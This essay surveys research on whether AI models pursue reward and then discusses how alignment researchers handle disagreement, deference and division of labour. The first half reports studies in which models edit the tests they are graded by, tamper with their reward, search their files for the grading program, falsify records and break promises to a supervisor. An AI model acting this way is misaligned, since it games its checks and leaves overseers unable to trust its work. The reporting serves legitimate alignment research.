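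In Anthropic's experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, researchers tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards modifying its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as support for his prediction, while Højmark and colleagues cite the same experiment when they warn that a system might try to seize the reward process. The result is decent evidence that models of that period rarely tampered with their reward, even when encouraged. It doesn't show whether they chose their ordinary actions to get reward, and Turner grants that nobody had data on this.

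He did not think reading a model's reasoning would settle it either. A model that writes about doing something "to get higher reward" may just mean doing well, or may be copying what it has read about AI systems. It may also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. His 2022 claim was only about the last of these.

One reader replied that the evidence counted against pure reward optimizers but in favour of something close to them. OpenAI's o3 seemed to want to "solve the task", and it sometimes found new ways to do so that training had never rewarded. Its version of the task was closer to what the score measured than to what people intended. Another reader explained that by an AI system wanting reward, he meant that it does things that would score highly on a scoring program nobody had tampered with.

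In Chalmers's numbering, reward₁ is the number the computer records and reward₂ is the number the untampered scoring program would give. Turner's essay is mainly about reward₁, whereas many people who worry about reward-seeking seem to mean reward₂. Developers who expect systems to pursue reward₁ should work on protecting the computer that records it, but that protection does little good if systems pursue reward₂, because the flaws are then in the scoring program.

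Reward hacking is also evidence about whether a reward must specify good behaviour perfectly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding problems and rewarded any solution that passed the tests, without checking how it passed. Both models learned to edit the tests, so a flawed scoring rule can produce a bad habit. But developers can sometimes change what a model learns from the same rule. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it is no longer disobedience. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly prevents reward hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour, though models can still generalise badly. This gives some support to Turner's view that a reward can produce good behaviour without describing it perfectly.

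### What Turner changed his mind about

In the same reply, Turner wrote that he now found direct reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022, for three reasons. Language models are trained on many descriptions of AI systems that chase reward, and may come to act like them. Giving a model almost any priority, including reward, also seemed easier than he had expected. And language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start.

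The third reason undermines his original assumption that a system early in training would know nothing about reward until it had learned to care about other things. In 2022 he was picturing a robot trained from scratch, and wrote that he had not yet analysed what happens when developers start from a language model.

He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a system into a reward optimizer. He has said that to prove him wrong, someone would have to publish a system that chose a higher reward over a completed task more than 70% of the time in varied settings, and that also tried to influence the reward signal itself. This would have to happen without anyone telling the system to maximize reward or training it on examples of doing so.

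### Models that reason about their graders

In March 2026 OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story a task presents. They studied versions of o3 saved during capabilities training, before any safety training.

The model increasingly reasoned about how its answers would be scored, which is called metagaming, in tests of both its alignment and its abilities. In the alignment tests, it mentioned that its alignment might be under test in 20.6% of answers, up from 2%. It also began to search its files for the program it assumed was grading it. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a task where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed. Successful reward hacking, in which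 the model gets reward by cheating, remained very rare in training.

These findings bear on whether models pursue reward. They count against Turner's early assumption and against Ngo's guess that a system would probably become superhuman before it learned a goal as abstract as reward. But a model can reason about a grader without wanting its approval. In one task, the model considered more and more possibilities about what the grader would reward, while its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

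Further training before release had mixed effects. In a task that tempts the model to falsify safety records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another, where a high score would stop developers from releasing the model, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't know whether the drop in the first task means the model learned better motives or only stopped writing its reasoning down.

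### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether beliefs about a grader affect what a model does. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leaders want honesty, while the other copy's documents reverse the two. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

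With an early version of o3, the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. With a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

They also tested choices with no moral significance, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over its training, o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference when that conflicted with the preferences of users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. Its choices changed much less when neither preference was the grader's, so it had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described. The increase was clear in two of their four main coding tests, and the results were mixed in the other two.

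They then applied the method to Redwood's reward hackers. In a choice between two ways of writing a list in code, the average shift towards the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15 after it learned to hack. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit tests.

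This is the best evidence so far for a version of pursuit, but it does not meet Turner's conditions because neither experiment made the model choose between its task and its reward. In one, the model was finishing its task when it broke its promise. In the other, it could finish a coding task with either kind of quotation mark. One transcript comes closer, in which a user asked for an odd number and a late version of o3 answered 4 because hidden text suggested that the grader rewarded even numbers. The researchers say they picked their transcripts by hand.

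The study also can't distinguish Christiano's view from the narrower one Ngo settled on in 2022, when he doubted only that a system would want reward for its own sake over the long term. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a system as reward-seeking whether or not it wants reward for its own sake. They studied a single training run, on short tasks, in models without safety training.

Anthropic researchers found internal signs that Claude Fable 5 was tracking its grader even when the model did not mention the grader. When they suppressed these signals, the model behaved differently and scored lower in training. But a reader of the summary by Højmark and colleagues quotes the system card, which describes the effects as mostly superficial, such as changes in style and presentation. The researchers saw no serious increase in misbehaviour, and the signals were weaker when people were using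 the model than in training.

People still disagree about what such findings mean. In a 2026 discussion, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one writer argued that Claude Opus acts more as if it were obeying an overpowering urge than trying to satisfy a judge. One of the Højmark study's authors replied that he did not know what would now convince the writer that models adapt to what they believe graders want. The writer also asked what "the narrative of the scenario" meant in OpenAI's definition of metagaming.

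### Who would have done better by moving

In the earlier example, the researcher's credence was 0.7 and her colleague's was 0.2. One way to score a credence is to square its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better.

| Credence | Score if the claim is true | Score if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

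If "pursue reward" means adjusting one's behaviour to what one believes a grader rewards, the 2026 experiments suggest that the claim is true of at least some systems. In that case, the researcher would have done worse by moving to 0.45, and her colleague would have done better. Turner defined it as choosing reward over a completed task, which nobody has shown in a system with ordinary training. If nobody ever does, the researcher would have done better by moving to 0.45, and her colleague would have done worse.

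Moving halfway helps whichever of them was further from the truth, and in 2022 neither knew who that was. Someone with an even chance of being either of them would expect to score about 0.37 by standing firm if the claim is true, and 0.27 if it is false. Moving to 0.45 would give a score of 0.30 or 0.20, which is lower, and so better, by about 0.06 in both cases. She would have done better still to ask her colleague which claim he was denying, and then to hold a higher credence in the broad claim than in the strict one. A credence of 0.45 in both would now look too low for the broad claim and probably too high for the strict one.

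Turner's own case supports moving partway. In 2022 Christiano remarked, in a reply to Ngo, that AI systems would obviously understand reward during training. Turner later accepted much the same point about language models, and by 2025 it was one of his reasons for thinking reward optimization more likely. If he had moved partway towards Christiano's view in 2022, he would have shifted in the same direction as he later did for his own reasons.

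## What happens when researchers explain their disagreements to each other

A researcher waiting for a colleague's explanation needs some idea of how much such explanations usually change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tested this twice with people who disagreed about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Both times, the two sides argued at length and hardly changed their views.

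### Four months of argument, then eight more weeks

The first test was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who helped write up the results, counts 169 forecasters. About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting political events. The organisers gave them incentives to share their most persuasive arguments. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

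When the results came out in the summer of 2023, some readers thought the participants had not argued enough. Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and pointed out that they had to discuss it alongside a dozen other questions. The institute had already run a more intensive test that April and May. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 skeptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI spent eight weeks on one main question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

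Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, debated on a forum and met an opponent on a video call every two weeks.

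| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, highest | 3% | 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, lowest | 4% | 2.4% |

The most worried skeptic was still less worried than the least worried member of the other group. Meeting in the middle would have put both medians at about 12.6% by ordinary averaging, or 1.8% by the geometric mean of the odds. Neither median came close to either figure. If the researcher at 0.7 lowered her odds in the same proportion as the concerned group's median, she would end at about 0.64.

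The discussion caused little of even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned a consideration that a skeptic might have raised, about how often other species died out after humans arose. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one changed theirs to correct a typing error.

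Participants also summarised each other's best arguments, and the summaries mostly matched what the other side had said. However, one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. A person can also summarise an argument accurately without seeing why it persuades anyone, as Cotra did with Ngo's claim in the 2022 exchange about reward. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

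### What kept the two sides apart

The participants looked for cruxes, which in this project meant questions that would have an answer by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most on average. They and the organisers thought of about 250 and made forecasts on 33. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The typical pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart and expected to be 21.5 points apart once they knew the answer, so the question accounted for about 5% of their disagreement.

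Part of the reason is that a coherent skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever raising it to 1%, so the skeptics could not have expected any question to move them far. The two groups were also unsure about different things. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the skeptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of an AI system that actually sought power.

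One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. If so, participants whose views barely changed after weeks of hearing their opponents' reasons expected to change them on learning only what people they trusted had concluded.

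The two groups agreed about more than you would expect from the headline figures. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The skeptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes in the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

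The two groups reached these dates from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A researcher may explain such an argument clearly and still not persuade a colleague who distrusts arguments of that kind.

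### Who forecast AI progress better

One way to choose between two groups that cannot persuade each other is to see whose predictions come true. The tournament's short-run questions were almost no help in making this choice. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's most and least accurate groups differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations. Experts and superforecasters did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than simple algorithms.

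The gap has been wider on AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd forecast a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most people did, but AI systems had reached 94% by September.

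The tournament's forecasts of when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad fit the same pattern. Superforecasters predicted 2035 and experts predicted 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal level by 2025.

Forecasters have sometimes been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers in another survey with that year's results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the best system scored 72.6%. Their only large error was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where their forecast was 20 points too low.

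Someone who had deferred to the superforecasters because of their general record should now defer to them less about the speed of AI. Their record on speed is weaker evidence of how well they judge the danger, because the skeptics already thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, and neither group treated progress in most AI capabilities as a strong crux. Todd's results count against expecting AI to take until 2450 to displace humans, but they hardly weaken doubts about whether an AI system would want to kill everyone or be able to.

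Forecasters do change their minds when events surprise them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters on a panel surveyed in April and May 2026 had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

### People who have not heard the arguments

Many AI researchers, unlike the skeptics in the collaboration, have not read the case for AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation. In his table, 63% had never heard of instrumental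 convergence or had only heard the name. (His abstract gives a conflicting figure, that just 21% had heard of it.) A third had never heard of the alignment problem itself or had only heard the name.

The least concerned participants were the least familiar with these ideas. Perhaps they would worry more if they had heard the arguments, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Only 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. Still, his survey shows that a researcher should not assume a colleague in machine learning has considered her reasons and rejected them.

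An experiment at Harvard in March 2026 comes closer to showing the effect of hearing an argument for the first time. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. He then took objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, as well as questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the risk estimates that 89 people gave before and after the event.

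| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly what one would expect if familiar listeners had already taken the arguments into account. But if hearing the case permanently raised people's estimates by 12 points, those who already knew it well should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, and they did not. The newcomers' increase may fade, or later arguments may offset it. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with it.

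### Conversations on the record

Alignment researchers have sometimes published their private arguments. In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released a series of conversations between Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic about AI, and several people who are less so, including Ngo. Yudkowsky was drawing conclusions from a theory of how any system that makes powerful plans must think. Ngo did not understand the theory, so he could not follow the reasoning. He said that when Yudkowsky told him something followed from the theory, he learned about as much as if George Soros had told him that something followed from Soros's theory of markets.

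Ngo therefore asked for impressive predictions the theory had made in advance, as a substitute for understanding it. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test, and compared it to asking Newton for a valuable object made using calculus before letting him use calculus on the planets. Ngo answered that calculus was well defined, and that he wanted predictions because they help distinguish a precise idea from a suggestive metaphor.

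Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, then tried to summarise the debate. Yudkowsky objected that the summary presented an argument as his main one when he had tailored it to Ngo's questions, and that it described the problem in terms he did not use. Shah remained more optimistic than Yudkowsky and gave three reasons, including a fair chance that AI systems will end up with good enough goals without much effort. The exchange produced a better account of what each of them thought. Shah also wished the debate had spent longer on whether AI systems of limited ability could do useful alignment research.

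Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2070. Soares gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to three steps of the argument, which multiply to 77%, and thought that was a little low. They discussed the steps in detail, and the written replies mostly identify where their assumptions differ. Carlsmith later raised his estimate, but the timing alone does not show that Soares persuaded him.

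In December 2022 Christiano talked on Slack with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Christiano expected alignment to receive between 5% and 50% of total investment in AI, and Alfour expected between 1% and 5%. They soon found that Alfour would not count much of the spending as real alignment work, so the two ranges were estimates of different things. Alfour had also misunderstood Christiano's plan for using one AI system to supervise another. He thought the supervisor would have less information than the system it watched, but Christiano meant both to be parts of one model with the same information.

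Once Christiano had explained this, Alfour's objection became more specific. He feared that even a well-supervised system would become part of a larger arrangement of machines and tools that nobody had aligned. Christiano agreed that even a notepad lets a system think in ways it otherwise could not. By the end they had a much better list of their differences, but neither had revised his probabilities.

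This result is common elsewhere in science. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds.

### How people use advice and concessions

In experiments that Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger published in 2000, people answered factual questions, such as the year of a historical event, and could revise their answers after seeing a stranger's answer without the reasons behind it. They gave their own answers more weight than the stranger's. Yaniv and Kleinberger explained this by saying that people know their own reasons but not their adviser's. Researchers are in the same position when they don't yet understand why a colleague disagrees with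 them.

In experiments where people receive advice, they typically move about 30% of the way towards it. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that this average is misleading, because people often keep their own answer or adopt the adviser's instead of combining the two. Most of their participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged the two answers.

A researcher loses little accuracy by leaning somewhat towards her own view, and much more by dismissing some colleagues completely. Suppose two people are equally good judges, their errors are independent, and each alone has an average squared error of 1. Someone who always averages the two answers reduces this to 0.5. Someone who always moves 30% of the way towards the other person's answer gets 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Someone who ignores the other answer 40% of the time and averages the rest of the time also moves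 30% on average, but her error is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. A researcher gains less from colleagues who have read the same papers, because their errors are less independent of hers.

How someone explains a view also affects whether others accept it. *Change My View*, by Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, studied 3,051 debates on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. A language model labelled the tactics in each reply. Conceding a point was the best predictor of success (coefficient +0.86), followed by showing empathy (+0.39). Challenging the other person's assumptions (−0.37) and using logic and evidence (−0.16) were both associated with less success.

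Freeborn and colleagues explain this with a model in which evidence affects a claim only through a background assumption. In the dispute about reward, the assumption might be that human motives are a good guide to those of AI systems. Suppose the claim that AI systems will pursue reward has a probability of 0.2 if the assumption is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. If one person gives the assumption a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, they will give the claim probabilities of 0.25 and 0.65. If they move to 0.6 and 0.4 on the assumption, their probabilities for the claim will be 0.4 and 0.5. On this account, a concession works because it brings the two people's background assumptions closer together.

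That may be right, but polite replies may also be longer or more common on topics where people change their minds easily, and Freeborn and colleagues have not yet controlled for either. Some replies labeled as logic may also merely mention evidence. In any case, a concession can make false claims as well as true ones more persuasive. A researcher whose colleague is unusually gracious should expect to be persuaded more often and treat being persuaded as weaker evidence.

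### Three explanations for a small change

When two people explain their views to each other and neither changes their mind, each may already have taken the other's arguments into account. The arguments may also have been weak, or the people may have been stubborn.

If a person's estimate already accounted for the arguments, she should have been able to list them beforehand and say roughly how strong she would find them. She should still change her estimate when she hears a new argument. The Harvard results fit this explanation, and so do the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, who had already heard the main arguments. But people who know the arguments may have publicly committed to a position, which could also keep them from changing their estimates. A better test is how people respond to arguments that are new to everyone.

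Someone who expects a good argument and hears a weak one should move away from the speaker's view, because their current credence should already equal the average of the credences they expect to hold afterward. If both sides in the collaboration had been disappointed in this way, their views should have moved apart, but the medians moved slightly closer together. Weak arguments can explain this result only if the participants expected them to be weak and had already allowed for that. One reader of the results argued that an argument that fails to move many smart people with good records is probably not good enough. This is a fair reason for outsiders to doubt the argument, but it is also a reason to doubt the skeptics' case, which failed to move the concerned group very far.

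Karger and colleagues favour something like stubbornness as the explanation. They find the lack of movement in the tournament puzzling if the participants were good Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate suggests a bias, but the extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence because someone can sensibly think that the danger is decades away.

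People may also seem stubborn because no one has answered their particular reasons. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which a chatbot answered people's specific evidence for a conspiracy theory and durably weakened their belief in it. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs were nearly immune to evidence. A colleague who is unmoved by general explanations may still be persuaded by a reply to the reason she relies on most.

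The best test of stubbornness is to have people write down in advance what would change their minds and by how much. The participants in the collaboration did this for their cruxes, most of which will be resolved by 2030. Anyone who said a certain finding would triple her estimate, but doesn't change it after that finding comes in, will need to explain why.

A researcher can apply the same test to herself, and the result affects what she should believe before her colleague explains anything. Suppose she gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and expects from experience to stay near 0.7 after he explains his view. If she expects this because she has already allowed for the sort of argument he is likely to make, she has good reason to stay at 0.7. But if she was right only half the time in similar past disputes where she held about 0.7 and refused to move, she should be nearer 0.5 now, even if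 she is sure that nothing he says will persuade her.

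## What to believe and what to work on

Suppose the researcher lowers her credence from 0.7 to 0.5 because a capable colleague disagrees with her. She still sees no flaw in her own argument, and judging by the arguments alone, she would say 0.7. Both numbers are useful to her, but she can't decide what to work on from either one alone.

### Two credences for one claim

Gregory Lewis suggested that modest people report two credences, which effective altruists call an independent impression and an all-things-considered credence. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the first idea to Rolf Nelson, a reader of the blog Overcoming Bias, who complained that there was no accepted term for people's opinions "before they factored in the opinions of the others".

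An independent impression can still take account of other people's reasons. *Independent impressions* (MichaelA, 2021) defines it as leaving out only the fact that those people hold their views. If the colleague explains his argument and the researcher finds it good, her impression should change too.

In *Six Roles for Inclination*, the philosopher Zach Barnett makes a similar distinction with the example of Ash, who plays on a logic team with a stronger player, Violet. Ash sees that Violet has a different answer, checks her own working and finds a mistake. Her impression has changed, because she can now derive Violet's answer herself. In another case, Ash finds no mistake but decides that she must have misremembered what "tautology" means, since Violet disagrees. Her impression stays the same, because her only reason for doubting her memory is Violet's answer.

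People who report only their overall credences can mislead anyone collecting opinions. Barnett imagines two equally good doctors who reach different diagnoses. After they compare notes, one suspends judgement and the other doesn't budge. A patient who looks only at their final opinions will favour the stubborn doctor, whose judgement then counts twice. Similarly, suppose the researcher at 0.7 meets her colleague at 0.2 and moves to 0.45, while he stays where he is. A newcomer who averages their current credences will get 0.325, although the average of their impressions is 0.45.

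One reader of MichaelA's post wondered whether anyone can keep the two numbers separate for long. The worry is reasonable, because a researcher who has heard a respected colleague's view may start to find her own argument less convincing without having found a flaw in it. She can partly avoid this by writing down her impression before asking for her colleague's.

### Voting for the less likely answer

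Ash's team has five players, who vote on each problem without discussing it, and the team scores if a majority votes correctly. Ash reaches an answer, p, and then glimpses Violet's answer sheet, which has not-p. Suppose Violet is right 85% of the time, the other four players are each right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The odds of being right are 17:3 for Violet and 3:1 for Ash. Given that they disagree, the odds for p are 9:17, so Ash's credence in her own answer should be only about 0.35.

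She should vote for it anyway. Her vote changes the result only when the other four players are split, with Violet and one teammate on not-p and two teammates on p. In that case, three ordinary players, including Ash, have independently arrived at p. The odds for p are

(3 × 3 × 3) / (17/3 × 3) = 27/17

or a probability of about 0.61. So p is probably wrong, but it is probably right in the cases where her vote matters. If everyone votes for her own answer, the team is right 91.8% of the time. If Ash alone copies Violet, this falls to 90.0%, and if everyone copies Violet, it falls to 85%.

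Barnett sets Violet's reliability at 90%, which makes the team right about 93% of the time when everyone votes independently and 90% when everyone copies her. With those figures, the team's accuracy doesn't change if Ash alone copies Violet, but it falls if several players do. Barnett also accepts that Ash should defer if Violet is far more reliable, say 99% against 60%. Ash should also defer if their errors tend to coincide, for example because Violet fails only on advanced problems that Ash can't solve either.

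Alignment researchers face a version of Ash's choice when they score proposals on a funding panel. A panel that will combine its members' scores can often do better if they score from their independent impressions, but a member who has to decide alone should use her all-things-considered credence.

### How a group can copy a mistake

In an information cascade, people follow those who spoke before them and stop adding evidence of their own. Suppose researchers take turns judging whether a training method is safe, and at first consider both answers equally likely. Each studies the method privately and gets the right answer two-thirds of the time. She then hears the earlier verdicts and announces whichever answer now seems more probable, or the answer she reached privately if the two are tied.

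Suppose the first two say "safe", but the third researcher's own study suggests that the method is unsafe. The two earlier verdicts each double the odds that it is safe, and her own finding halves them:

2 × 2 × 1/2 = 2

The odds are 2:1 for "safe", so the third researcher says "safe". The fourth knows she would have said this whatever she had found, so he learns nothing from her verdict. He is in the same position she was in, so he says "safe" too, as does everyone after him.

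The first two researchers are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, their findings cancel out, and the next two start afresh. The group therefore has a one-in-five chance of settling on the wrong answer, however many people join it. If 25 researchers had instead reported their own findings and taken a majority vote, they would have been right about 96% of the time.

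Everyone in this example reasons sensibly, but the third researcher's verdict, though her best guess, hides what her own study found. She could instead say that the method is probably safe given the others' conclusions, but that her own study suggests otherwise. The fourth researcher would then have three findings to work with instead of two. TsviBT, a writer on LessWrong, recommends this in *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), advising people who change their probability because of others' opinions to share the original figure as well. He also advises them to name their sources, so that a listener who hears the same claim from two people can tell whether it came from one place.

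### Why research needs a detailed view

Rohin Shah thinks the long debate over whether to defer is mostly irrelevant to doing good research. The debate is about how to reach correct conclusions, but research is meant to find out things nobody knows yet, and he thinks a person needs a detailed view of their own to do that.

In one example, Bob is new to alignment and asks Alice, an expert, what he should work on. She says "robustness", meaning roughly that AI systems should keep behaving well in unfamiliar conditions. Her answer summarises a detailed picture of what could go wrong and which solutions might help. If Bob starts a robustness project without that picture, he will probably improve a kind of robustness that Alice didn't have in mind and that does little for alignment.

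Bob thinks about the problem himself and concludes that impact regularization, which discourages AI systems from having large side effects, would be more valuable than the robustness work Alice favors. If he had to bet on who was right, he should probably bet on Alice. But Shah supposes that Bob has a 1% chance of making valuable progress on robustness, which he doesn't really understand, and a 50% chance on impact regularization. Robustness would have to be 50 times as valuable to be the better choice for him. Shah makes an exception if Alice has time to supervise Bob, because he might then do more good by carrying out her plans.

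Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, is less enthusiastic about forming one's own view. When he entered the field, people told him to do so, and he found the pressure so stressful that he almost gave up. He thinks a newcomer can usually reach truer beliefs by averaging the opinions of several experts. But he also thinks that if ten good researchers all believe different things, a newcomer might reasonably give each view 10% credence and still get more done by picking one researcher at random and working wholeheartedly on that person's agenda.

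Shah objected that Nanda had understated how important a detailed view is for research. Nanda agreed that it is important for anyone who wants to lead alignment research, but he had also been writing for people in policy and operations, who need one less. They still disagree about how people form such a view. Nanda thinks it comes mostly from doing research and talking to people, while Shah says he formed his by shutting himself in his room for months to think, read and talk with other students.

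The figures of 1% and 50% are invented, and a real gap may be much smaller, but the argument holds as long as there is some gap. A researcher who accepts her colleague's verdict without knowing his reasons has learned something about which project matters, but very little about how to carry it out.

### What a copied belief leaves out

In 2022 TsviBT listed about a dozen dangers of deference. Several arise because people copy a belief without learning the reasons behind it. If a researcher's only reason to believe that AI systems will pursue reward is that Christiano thinks it likely, she cannot tell which experiments would count against that belief. When a new result appears, she has to wait for him to comment before she knows what to think.

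People can also adopt a belief because they wrongly think someone they respect holds it. They may infer the belief from that person's actions, even though the person acted for other reasons, such as keeping up appearances. For example, someone who sees a laboratory hire a team to study reward hacking might conclude that its leaders expect reward-seeking, when they only wanted to reassure customers.

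If people trust someone because others already do, a small early lead can grow into great authority without any further evidence of good judgement. A person who intends to defer whatever she finds also has little reason to investigate, so the group learns less.

TsviBT recalls in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) that when people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he told them how it might help explain what kinds of agents are possible. He now wishes he had said he was working on it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. He thinks many people who deferred to Yudkowsky put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. If they had said they were deferring, others could have examined Yudkowsky's reasons instead of facing what looked like a broad consensus.

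Nobody can become an expert on vaccines, tariffs, quantum gravity and car rental all at once, so he suggests picking one question each month or year to study properly. He thinks it is respectable to rely on someone else for the rest, as long as you say so. Someone who defers in this way can still be open to argument, because she can say what would make her stop trusting her source, such as a visible error in a step that matters to the source's case.

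Wei Dai, another longtime LessWrong writer, objected that this was the wrong lesson to draw from Yudkowsky's influence. Dai had disputed several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements at the time, and thought people planning to spend their careers on AI risk could have become experts on those questions first. TsviBT replied that each question could take a career, and that he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less. Dai's point is strong for the few questions that a researcher's whole programme depends on. For someone who works on reward, one such question is whether AI systems will pursue it.

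### Dividing the work

A field can also suffer if all its members work on what they consider most likely to succeed, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990. Suppose ten researchers know of two approaches to aligning an AI system, exactly one of which can work. All ten think there is a 70% chance that it is the first. Each researcher assigned to the approach that can work has an independent 50% chance of finding the solution.

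| Working on the first approach | Working on the second | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.96 |

The tenth person adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the group's chances of success by joining the other nine on the first approach, and 15 points by working on the second. She doesn't need to believe in the second approach to choose it. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can also spread researchers across approaches, since a scientist who wants credit has a reason to avoid the most crowded one.

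Disagreement can also help a field divide its work. One reader of MichaelA's post argued that people should choose their research by their independent impressions, because the field's efforts would then roughly reflect the spread of its members' views. If everyone acted on the same all-things-considered credence, too many would pursue the most popular idea. People also know their own impressions in more detail and are often more motivated to act on them.

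MichaelA bases his own research and career decisions on his all-things-considered credences. He agreed about detail and motivation but not about the first argument. Alice and Bob may each be much better suited to the problem the other thinks matters most. If they trust each other's judgement, they may both prefer to swap problems. MichaelA wanted the field to spread its effort deliberately, as an investor spreads money over a portfolio. The reader answered that this requires knowing what everyone else is already working on, and a single researcher often doesn't know that.

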